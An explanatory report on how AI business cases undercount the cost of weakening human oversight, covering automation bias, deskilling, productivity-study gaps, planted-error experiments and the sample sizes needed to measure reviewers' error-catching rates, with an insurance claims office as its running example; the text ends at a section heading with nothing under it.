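# Counting the loss of human oversight in the economic case for AI deployment

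## What a business case for AI counts and what human oversight contributes

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to check its output, correct it and take over when it fails. Most organisations that bring AI into office work keep some oversight. They also tend to justify the deployment with a business case, a document that compares expected gains with expected costs to help managers decide whether to go ahead. The gains are mostly hours saved. Business cases often account for oversight only through an unstated assumption that the people who check the AI will keep checking it as well as they did in the first month, and could still do the work themselves if they had to. If that assumption fails, the deployment has a cost that the business case left out.

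### A claims office

Take an insurer that handles household claims. A pipe bursts, and the customer sends in a form, photographs and a plumber's invoice. A claims handler reads the file, checks the policy, decides what the insurer owes and writes the letter. Then the insurer buys an AI system that reads the file and drafts the decision, the amount and the letter. The handler now reads the draft and approves or changes it. Decisions that used to take days go out the same afternoon.

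Some of the drafts are wrong. For example, the system may miss an exclusion for slow leaks and propose a payment the insurer does not owe, or misread a date and refuse a claim from a customer whose cover was in force. The AI error rate (p) is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The error-catching rate (d) is the share of those errors that human reviewers find and correct. An error the handler misses costs the insurer or the customer money, and the loss per missed error (L) is the average of that cost, whoever bears it. Any estimate of what weaker checking costs starts from these three quantities.

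The German insurer Allianz works in much this way. In Project Nemo, which Allianz describes in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one task) handle steps from the coverage check to fraud detection on simple claims. A person makes the final payout decision, and processing takes hours instead of days. Allianz says its Insurance Copilot, a tool for claims staff, makes recommendations, while the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. In German pet insurance, however, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and the company sends cases to human experts when the system is uncertain. Under that rule, if the system makes a mistake with high confidence, no one reviews it before the money is paid.

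Other trades now divide work the same way. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites Google, where AI now generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it, and underwriters who sign off on risks that a model has scored.

### What the business case counts

The standard method behind a business case is cost-benefit analysis. The analyst lists the effects of a decision, puts a money value on as many of them as possible, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, explains the method in detail, and private firms use looser versions of it.

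Every figure in such an analysis is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which economists call the counterfactual and the Green Book calls "business as usual". In the claims office, the counterfactual is handlers writing the decisions themselves, slowly and with some mistakes. The counterfactual also changes over time. Some experienced handlers would have retired or grown careless anyway, so neither loss counts as an effect of the AI. An analyst who understates how well the old arrangement worked will make the new one look too attractive, and the opposite error is just as easy to make.

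Gains and losses also arrive in different years. To add them up, the analyst converts each one into today's money, its present value, using a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At the Green Book's rate of 3.5%, a benefit of £1,000 five years from now, after allowing for inflation, counts as £842 today. Parashuraman, reporting for Reuters in September 2026, wrote that the Treasury would cut the rate to 3%, which would raise that figure to about £863. For oversight, a higher rate shrinks the loss more than the gain, because the hours saved begin in the first week while a loss of skill builds up over years. The number of years counted matters at least as much as the rate. The Green Book's standard period for proposals other than buildings and infrastructure is ten years, and a business case that stops after one year will leave out most of any slow loss, whatever the discount rate.

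Analysts using this framework count fairly similar things. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) advises officials to identify the jobs and tasks that AI will affect, estimate how long staff now spend on them, and value the time saved at average salaries. It also lists shorter waits, service outside office hours and fewer errors as benefits. Its headline figure for the civil service is £6.3 billion a year in potential savings. To produce that figure, government analysts had a language model score more than 1.5 million tasks from 200,000 job descriptions on how far current AI tools could assist with or automate them. These scores measure how much work AI might take over, but they don't measure how well anyone would check the results.

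The Australian Government's *Measure return on investment*, written for businesses, uses nearly the same method. The business times the task today, times it again with AI, and multiplies the difference by the cost of staff time. It then subtracts the cost of licences, subscriptions, infrastructure and outside support. For the claims office, the result is the minutes saved per claim, valued at a handler's wage, less the price of the software. A careful insurer also compares quality, using results from the pilot.

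Both governments pay attention to errors. The UK framework has analysts compare the number of errors before and after automation and value the difference, and it warns that automated decision tools may in some cases increase incorrect decisions. The Australian guidance lists "ongoing oversight" among the costs that businesses often overlook. But this covers only the hours people spend reviewing, and an insurer can pay for those hours in full while the reviewing gets worse. Neither document mentions a decline in staff skill as a loss. This omission proves little about the UK framework, which covers only benefits and refers analysts to the Green Book for the rest of the appraisal. The Green Book has obvious places for such a loss, since it calls for counting the cost of risks, the maintenance needed to sustain a benefit, and harm to households outside the organisation. Cost-benefit analysis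 could therefore include weaker oversight, but analysts usually lack a number to enter for it.

### What the reviewers add

On most days the handlers seem to contribute little, because they mostly approve drafts that were already fine. Their most visible contribution is catching errors, and each error caught is worth the loss it would have caused.

They also give the insurer fallback capacity, the ability of staff to do the work when the AI fails or is unavailable. Singh and colleagues, who built a mathematical model of how much work a firm should leave to AI, extend this to cases the system can't handle. The insurer might need fallback capacity during an outage on the morning after a storm, or for a new kind of policy. The model separates an AI system's capability, meaning how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. A system can produce nearly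 faultless drafts and still go down for two days, and on those days the insurer needs staff who can do the work themselves, not just catch the AI's errors. Like insurance, fallback capacity has value even in a year when it isn't used.

Working on routine claims also trained the insurer's future reviewers. A handler who notices a missed exclusion learned the exclusions by writing several hundred decisions while someone more experienced corrected them. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a news feature in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara makes a similar point about software, arguing that AI tools can speed up senior engineers while harming younger workers, who benefit from working alongside experts.

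This kind of practice never had its own budget line because it came with the work at no extra cost. When the AI takes over the drafting, that practice ends, but the insurer's accounts don't show a cut.

### Checking less and knowing less

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can set in almost at once. For example, a handler in her third week with the system has approved two hundred good drafts in a row and has begun to skim. She would still find the exclusion if she were given the same file with no draft attached. The bias can presumably lift quickly as well, if a manager shortens the queue or one expensive mistake frightens the team. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, describes expert users over-relying on AI too, especially just outside their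 own specialty, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

What counts as "enough" in that definition depends on how frequent and serious the errors are. If they are rare and minor, a handler may be right to skim drafts rather than read every line. Skimming becomes a bias when the handler checks less than the errors warrant.

After three years of approving drafts, the same handler may read the file with full attention and still miss the problem because she no longer remembers how the exclusion works. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A colleague who joined after the system arrived may never have learned the exclusion. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats this as a direct threat to oversight, since a person needs solid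 knowledge of the field to step in when automation fails.

The measure for both is unassisted performance, or how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. It is easier to apply to the veteran because her employer can compare her with how she performed before. The newcomer has no earlier performance to compare with, so the employer has to look at what previous recruits could do at the same stage.

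Careless checking and lost skill may each make the other worse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes deskilling to repeated automation bias, where each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but together they erode the skill. This is probably part of the explanation, but a handler who scrupulously checks every draft can also lose the ability to write decisions from scratch, because she has stopped doing it.

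Analysts have reason to keep the two apart because they cause different losses at different times. Reduced checking lets errors through from the first weeks, and the insurer can fix it by changing how the job works. It leaves fallback capacity mostly intact, because a bored handler who still knows the policies can take over during an outage. Lost skill does little harm in the first year, but later it lowers both the error-catching rate and the fallback capacity, and recovery takes practice. *AI as Teammate* calls restoring the displaced practice a straightforward remedy in principle. The newcomer never had that practice, so the insurer has to pay for training from the beginning.

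### Why the loss stays out of sight

When the AI gets a claim wrong and the handler approves its decision, the records show no difference between that decision and any other approved one until an auditor opens the file or the customer complains. Customers who were wrongly refused sometimes complain, but those who were overpaid mostly don't, so even the errors that come to light underrepresent overpayments.

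The insurer's own statistics can be misleading in the same way. If handlers corrected fewer drafts this quarter than last, the AI may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped looking for errors. To tell which, the insurer needs a way to find out which drafts were wrong without relying on the handlers. One method is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real drafts and see whether handlers catch them. The before-and-after comparison in the UK government's benefits framework has the same problem, because after automation an office can count only the errors that somebody found.

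Lost skill stays hidden because the AI makes up for it. Claims handled per day, waiting times and customer satisfaction are all measured while people use the system, so they can keep improving while people get worse at working without it. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

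*AI as Teammate* argues nearly the opposite, that deskilling is the easiest to see of the harms it discusses, because people who once did well on an assessment now do worse. The disagreement is mostly about workplaces. Medical trainees sit assessments, but few claims handlers do once they have qualified. An insurer could see any decline in its handlers' skill by having them work a batch of old claims once a year with the AI switched off. The test would take each handler away from the queue for perhaps a day, and the lost work would show up in the month's figures straight away.

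## What AI productivity studies measure, and why most stop before missed errors and skill loss appear

An insurer that doesn't want to take its handlers off the queue for a test might turn to published research instead. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) reviewed 45 studies of people working with generative AI and estimated that it raises productivity on a task by about 17% on average. An analyst can put a figure like that straight into a business case, but it omits any effects that the studies didn't measure or didn't run long enough to detect.

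### Four things to look for

Suppose the software vendor shows the insurer a trial in which handlers using AI closed 30% more claims than colleagues without it. A closed claim counts as output whether the decision was right or wrong. If the handlers had stopped reading the AI's drafts and approved them all, the gain would have been larger.

A six-week trial is long enough for people to start checking AI output less carefully, but probably too short for them to lose much skill.

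It also matters who judged the work, because people can be poor judges of their own. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software development, the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but measurements showed it had made them 19% slower. If people can misjudge their own speed by that much, their opinion of how many errors they caught is weak evidence. An outside expert is a better judge, provided she opens the claim file, because a letter that applies the wrong exclusion can still be clear and polite.

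Assisted results can hide a loss of skill, so it also helps to know whether anyone tested the handlers again at the end without the AI. Only a few studies include such a test.

The pooled 17% gain combines measures of output and quality. Coupé and Wu found 35 studies that measured speed or quantity and 25 that measured quality, and many did both. But quality there meant things like how creative a story was or how useful a design seemed, which doesn't show how many of the AI's errors went uncaught. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Researchers tend to publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and one standard correction for this cut the estimate to 7.4%, while another left it near 17%.

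*The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship* (Calvino, Reijerink and Samek, 2025), a review of experiments for the OECD, identified two gaps in the research: the long-term effects on businesses, and how well workers understand the limitations of AI. The second gap is a problem because the gains depend partly on users' ability to evaluate AI output, according to a companion article, the OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025).

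### What 23 programming studies measured

Coupé and Wu found more studies of coding than of any other kind of work. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) carefully counted what researchers measured in coding studies. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. This one started from about 10,000 records and kept 23 studies that compared people programming with and without AI.

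Fourteen of the studies measured productivity. Nine timed tasks, four counted commits (saved bundles of changes to a program) and one counted lines of code. None of these measures counts errors. Maier and colleagues took only one productivity outcome from each study, so some of the fourteen may also have recorded errors, and they weren't searching for studies of error-catching. Their count describes what goes into the headline productivity figure, which people making a business case are likely to use.

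They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary, with a small correction for small samples. The pooled effect on productivity was g = 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person using AI would be more productive than about 63% of people without it.

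That average combines an effect of 0.73 in laboratories with 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, where volunteers and firms develop software in public. The last two do not differ reliably from zero. Maier and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks are short and structured, while real projects involve old code, coordination with colleagues and quality checks. The work of oversight may therefore explain part of the difference, since laboratory participants have little reason to check code thoroughly when nobody will use or maintain it afterwards. Study quality may also matter. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, although a gap that size could be due to chance.

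Ten studies measured learning by comparing students' exam results after a period of study with or without AI. The pooled gain was small (g = 0.14) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students who had studied with AI did much better than the comparison group when they could use AI in the exam (g = 0.76), but no better when they couldn't (g = −0.06). An employer who looks only at assisted work could easily mistake better results with AI for learning.

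Only three studies allowed AI in the exam, and Maier and colleagues rated all three at high or critical risk of bias. The interval around the −0.06 runs from −0.36 to 0.24, so that estimate isn't evidence of harm either. On average, the students who learned with AI did about as well unaided as those who learned without it. This is evidence against a large never-skilling effect, at least over courses that mostly lasted less than ten weeks. The result can't show whether AI causes deskilling, because the students had little skill to lose.

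Only one of the 23 studies, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' laboratory experiment with novice programmers, measured both productivity and learning. The other 22 cannot show whether the people who worked faster also learned less.

### The best-known workplace experiments

The experiments that business cases cite most often all began before 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. They are still worth reading to see which outcomes they measured.

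Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained around 30%, while the most skilled gained little speed and had slightly worse conversations. The study also provides some rare evidence on what happens when agents lose the assistant, because they stayed above their pre-AI baseline during software outages.

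Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. Winn (2023) reported in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that the time taken fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. But the tasks didn't require precise factual accuracy, and the researchers thought hiring fact-checkers wasn't feasible, so a confident false statement could have earned a high grade.

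*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) analyses an experiment that the Boston Consulting Group ran in 2023 with 758 of its consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster, with better quality. The researchers gave a separate group a business problem they had picked because the AI would struggle with it. Of the consultants without AI, 84% solved it correctly, compared with 71% of those with AI and 60% of those who had also received an overview of how to write prompts. Graders nevertheless rated the AI users' answers as more coherent. Of the four experiments, only this one directly measured whether people overcame the AI's mistakes, and the drop in correct answers was large.

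*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines the biggest trials of programmers, which took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed third company. In these trials, 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks when they used an AI coding assistant. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. A completed task was a pull request, a set of code changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. Because the measure depends on a colleague's approval, it would also rise if colleagues approved work more readily.

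### Twice the code and no more reverts

Newer studies use better AI and cover much longer periods, and they show that the result depends strongly on the stage of production at which researchers measure it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools, ending with agents that work on their own. With all three in use, lines of code rose about seventeen-fold, commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (finished versions sent to users) by 30%. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

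Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it and prepare the release. This is partly good news for oversight, since a queue at the review stage suggests that some people are still checking the code. Demirer and colleagues could infer software quality only from ratings and downloads, so they can't say whether the released code was any worse.

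A firm can also relieve the bottleneck by reviewing less. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers over 28 months. By April 2026 pull requests per active developer had risen 2.09-fold. The researchers attribute a gain of about 46% to developers adopting AI and using it more, but can't say how much of the rest came from AI.

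Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers went from covering 19% of pull requests to 84%.

Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers also didn't follow their AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. The company's managers could reasonably take this as a sign that the lost human review hadn't been adding much, or that the automated reviewers had replaced it. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out some harm to quality, because these measures "miss defects, incidents, and maintainability".

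How good a proxy are reverts, then, for errors that reviewers missed? A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem. The expected number of reverts per AI-written change is roughly

p × (1 − d) × r

where p is the AI error rate, d is the error-catching rate, and r is the share of missed errors that someone later notices and reverts. Take 1,000 changes of which 5% are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the 50 errors, ten get through, and if engineers later revert half of those, the log shows five reverts. Now let the error-catching rate fall to 70%, so that fifteen errors get through. If engineers also look less closely at finished code and revert only a third of them, the log again shows five. Missed errors have risen by half and the revert rate hasn't moved.

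No one knows whether r has fallen at any company, but there are some signs that people read code less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers there wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no trace of AI use. Longer code may explain some of the drop, since a reviewer who makes the same number of comments on twice as many lines halves the rate.

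Measures closer to actual failures are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than individual output. Faros has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, and growth rates can look dramatic when the starting level is low. Still, its figures are compatible with the flat revert rate, because engineers often deal with an incident by writing a fix, which doesn't count as a revert.

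Reverts are probably a fair measure of errors that are easy to notice. Engineers will revert a change within the hour if it crashes the payment page, but they may never revert one that rounds a tax figure the wrong way. Firms most need careful reviewers for errors of the second kind. The number of reopened claims, the equivalent measure in the claims office, has the same weakness.

### Why the studies stop where they do

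Many trials are short. The writing tasks took under half an hour, and seven of the ten learning studies that Maier and colleagues found ran for less than ten weeks. Short duration is a well-documented cause but only a partial explanation, because the study by He and colleagues had more than two years of data and still did not measure missed errors directly.

The price of the data matters more. In *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, their slides on the developer trials, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that programmers' output is measurable because version-control software, which keeps a program's history, already records each unit of work. Counting these records costs a researcher very little, but finding out what a reviewer missed means paying someone to do the review again. The dominance of logged outcomes is documented, at least for programming, and we can infer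 fairly safely that researchers choose them because they are cheap.

Many kinds of work also lack ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer. Noy and Zhang's decision about fact-checkers is one documented example of this problem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues avoided it by using a task with a known solution, but real consulting projects and most insurance claims don't have one.

Some harm appears after a study has ended. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research on projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The projects sped up for a while but also accumulated technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. The evidence is mixed, since He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI had no more trouble maintaining it. Harm can also fall on people the researchers weren't measuring. At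 the company with the doubling target, the headline metric counted what authors produced, while reviewers took on the extra work. Both kinds of harm have some documentation in software, but for a claims office they are mostly inferred from how the work is organised.

It has become difficult to run trials that take the tool away. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers, that randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. METR (2026) explained that some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers from the earlier trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither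 result was statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

A test of unassisted performance would have the same problem. If the people who rely most on AI are the most likely to refuse, a voluntary test will tend to miss those who may have lost the most skill. This evidence shows reluctance only among individual programmers. Firms are probably reluctant too, since withdrawing AI reduces output and annoys staff. The closest evidence for this is that the companies in the developer trials eventually gave the control group access as well, which suited the business and ended the comparison.

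Models also change faster than skills do. At least six of the fourteen productivity studies in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 or Codex, a version of GPT-3 for code, and Demirer and colleagues note that most published estimates concern early tools. During the study by He and colleagues, Anthropic released three major models that the company's developers could use. This turnover probably discourages long studies, though that is an inference. A two-year study of skill loss would describe a tool that the firm had replaced several times. An old study may also overstate the losses from missed errors if newer models make fewer of them.

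Finally, many of the sponsors sell AI or had already decided to buy it. *AI and Productivity Report First Edition* (Cambon, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) described a Microsoft research programme intended to "measure and accelerate" the productivity gains from tools such as Microsoft's own Copilot. In the developer trials, the companies designed and ran the experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft. There is no direct evidence that these interests led anyone to leave out errors or skill loss, and there is some evidence against the strong version of that suspicion. Boston Consulting Group collected the data that showed its own consultants doing worse with AI, and the company that He and colleagues studied shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

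### How many errors a study would need

Even a researcher with plenty of time, no sponsor and a cooperative insurer would run into a problem of numbers. Say she suspects that handlers' error-catching rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, and she compares a group reviewing under the old conditions with a group reviewing under the new ones. By convention she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). The number of errors she needs in each group is about

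n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much the two catching rates would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the fall she wants to detect, so detecting a fall half as large takes nearly four times as many errors.

But n is the number of errors, and most drafts don't contain one. If the AI error rate is 1%, she needs 29,000 drafts per group to find 290 errors. Someone who reliably spots what the handlers missed then has to check every draft in full. At ten minutes each, checking both groups would take about 9,700 hours, or roughly six years of one person's working time.

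Speed is far easier to measure than error-catching, because every task yields a useful number. Detecting a productivity gain of g = 0.33, the pooled effect that Maier and colleagues found, takes about 144 people per group with one timed task each. In this example, a study of error-catching needs about two hundred times as many tasks, and an expert has to redo each of them.

The burden depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong:

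| Fall in error-catching rate | Errors needed per group | Tasks per group if 10% contain an error | Tasks per group if 1% do | Tasks per group if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 78 | 780 | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 10,900 | 109,000 | 1,090,000 |

As models improve, a decline in checking becomes harder to measure. It may also matter less because there are fewer errors to miss, unless the remaining errors are unusually expensive.

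These figures are low because the formula treats every error as an independent test. Some handlers are more careful than others, so ten errors seen by one handler provide less information than ten seen by different handlers. If each handler sees ten errors and the correlation between results for the same handler is 0.1, the number of errors needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 550 per group. That means 55 handlers in each group, more than many claims offices employ.

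Dell'Acqua and colleagues needed only 373 consultants for the problem that the AI handled badly, because all of them faced a task where following the AI was risky. An employer can get a similar advantage by planting errors, since it then knows where the mistakes are and doesn't have to pay anyone to search 29,000 files for them.

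## Estimating how many AI errors reviewers catch

Researchers have measured the error-catching rate (d) directly by planting errors in AI output and giving it to doctors, programmers and online office workers to check. Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so the misses reflect how people checked rather than any loss of skill over time. The rates run from under 10% to over 80%, depending mostly on the kind of mistake and the conditions of the review. An average would therefore be of little use to the insurer's analyst, who needs to know what changes the rate and which experiments resemble her own office.

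### Wrong advice that looks right

*Automation bias* is clearest when people do worse with wrong advice than with none, or than with good advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group's top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with sound advice.

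The trial didn't measure how often physicians caught AI errors, but an analyst can estimate this roughly from their diagnostic accuracy. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the whole difference in accuracy came from the other three, where the group given wrong advice scored about 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the wrong advice. If those physicians did as well as the group with good advice, the ones who read a wrong recommendation reached the right diagnosis only about half the time. A claims handler always sees the AI's draft, so the lower figure is the better guide for the insurer.

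*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to claims work. It asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves, and four of the seven they scored were wrong. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's rules about which figures count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. In a claims office, the equivalent errors would be a mistyped amount, an invoice date in place of the date of the leak, and a missed exclusion.

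Some of those misses may have had little to do with the AI, because the rules were hard. To tell which errors came from the AI's advice, a study needs a group that does the same task without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) includes such a group in an experiment where participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people misclassified about a third of the images. People without advice misclassified 4% of the same kind of image, so the advice accounted for nearly all the mistakes.

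Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

In other studies, people resisted AI, sometimes too much. Alex Moehring and collaborators gave hundreds of radiologists a diagnostic tool that, on its own, outperformed about three-quarters of them. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that the radiologists did no better with the tool than without it, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which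 physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. That is decent evidence that physicians in that clinic weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what share of its errors they caught.

### When errors are rare

About half of the AI's answers were wrong in the experiments on physicians and emissions figures. An insurer would not deploy a system with that error rate, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues,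 2026) reports that prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%.

Adding a second reviewer may not solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images, even though the researchers had told students the proportion in advance. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a vote helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

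Reviewers seem to miss rare errors in large part because they get bored. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Reviewers may also learn to distrust their own suspicions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI that rates teaching videos flagged 44% of planted errors but also 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, a handler who reviews 1,000 drafts, 5% of them wrong, would flag 22 real errors and raise 95 false alarms. If only 0.5% were wrong, she would flag about two real errors and raise about 100 false alarms, and she might understandably flag fewer drafts after that.

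These studies mostly involve images and no AI adviser. The nearest evidence from AI-assisted work comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks on two, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks on two. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They caught 12 of 24 when the silent defect came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that the alertness a failure produces can wear off very quickly.

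The programmers were also usually confident in the solution after missing a silent defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

### More drafts per reviewer

Reviewers may also have more to check. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. There is little direct evidence on how a doubling like that affects how well reviewers catch errors.

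In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A reviewer would get through about 33 tasks in six hours at the slower pace and about 62 at the faster one. But part of the extra time went on repairing the defect after the programmer had found it. The researchers also didn't assign the time, so programmers may have spent longer because something already looked wrong. The difference in times therefore doesn't establish that doubling the workload would turn catches into misses.

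*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which fixed the amount of checking in advance. An AI reviewer checked drafts about companies' finances and could look up a set number of lines in the original statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. This doesn't show how people behave, but it illustrates why halving the checking need not halve the number of errors caught, since the first lookup added 32 percentage points and later ones about eight each. A hurried handler who still makes the most useful check, such as comparing the exclusions with the cause of damage, may miss fewer errors than her employer fears.

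AI output may also take longer to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. This could reflect worse code or careful reviewers, but either way, a manager who assumes that review time per item will stay the same will plan for too few reviewers.

### What has helped

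The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing their results, they caught 51% in the second round. Practice with the interface may account for some of the improvement, but the effect was large, and telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with a warning that gave its general accuracy and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour came from the average rating by three other language models. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, and physicians with the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light is useful only when the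 other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

People can also do well when the tool makes checking easier. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited support for its answers. It was for people reviewing court cases in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor never responded. With it, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and made 62% fewer errors in judging the balance owed. The study measured all errors, not just those in the AI's advice, so it doesn't give a value for d, but it is a fair counterexample to the idea that adding AI makes review worse.

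Reviewers can also let more errors through when rejecting an answer takes extra work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to correct any AI figure they rejected, and those participants rejected fewer answers, including fewer wrong ones. If rejecting a draft means writing a new letter, some handlers will let a doubtful draft through.

### A first estimate for the claims office

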